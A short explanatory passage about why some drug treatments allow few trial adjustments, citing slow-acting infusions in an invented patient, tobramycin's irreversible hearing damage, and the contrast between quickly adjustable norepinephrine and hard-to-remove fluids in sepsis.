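Many drugs allow far fewer attempts. If each new infusion rate takes about two days to show its full effect, as in the invented patient B, a week allows three or four attempts, and the patient's kidney function may change during that week.

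Other effects can't be reversed. Tobramycin, for example, can permanently damage hearing, so a patient's sensitivity to it may be discovered too late to help them. Starting with small doses doesn't always solve this, because too little of an antibiotic can let the infection spread.

In sepsis treatment, a nurse or a program can correct a poor norepinephrine dose almost at once, but several liters of fluid are much harder to remove, and the harm may not appear until the next day. A doctor therefore needs a good forecast before giving fluid.
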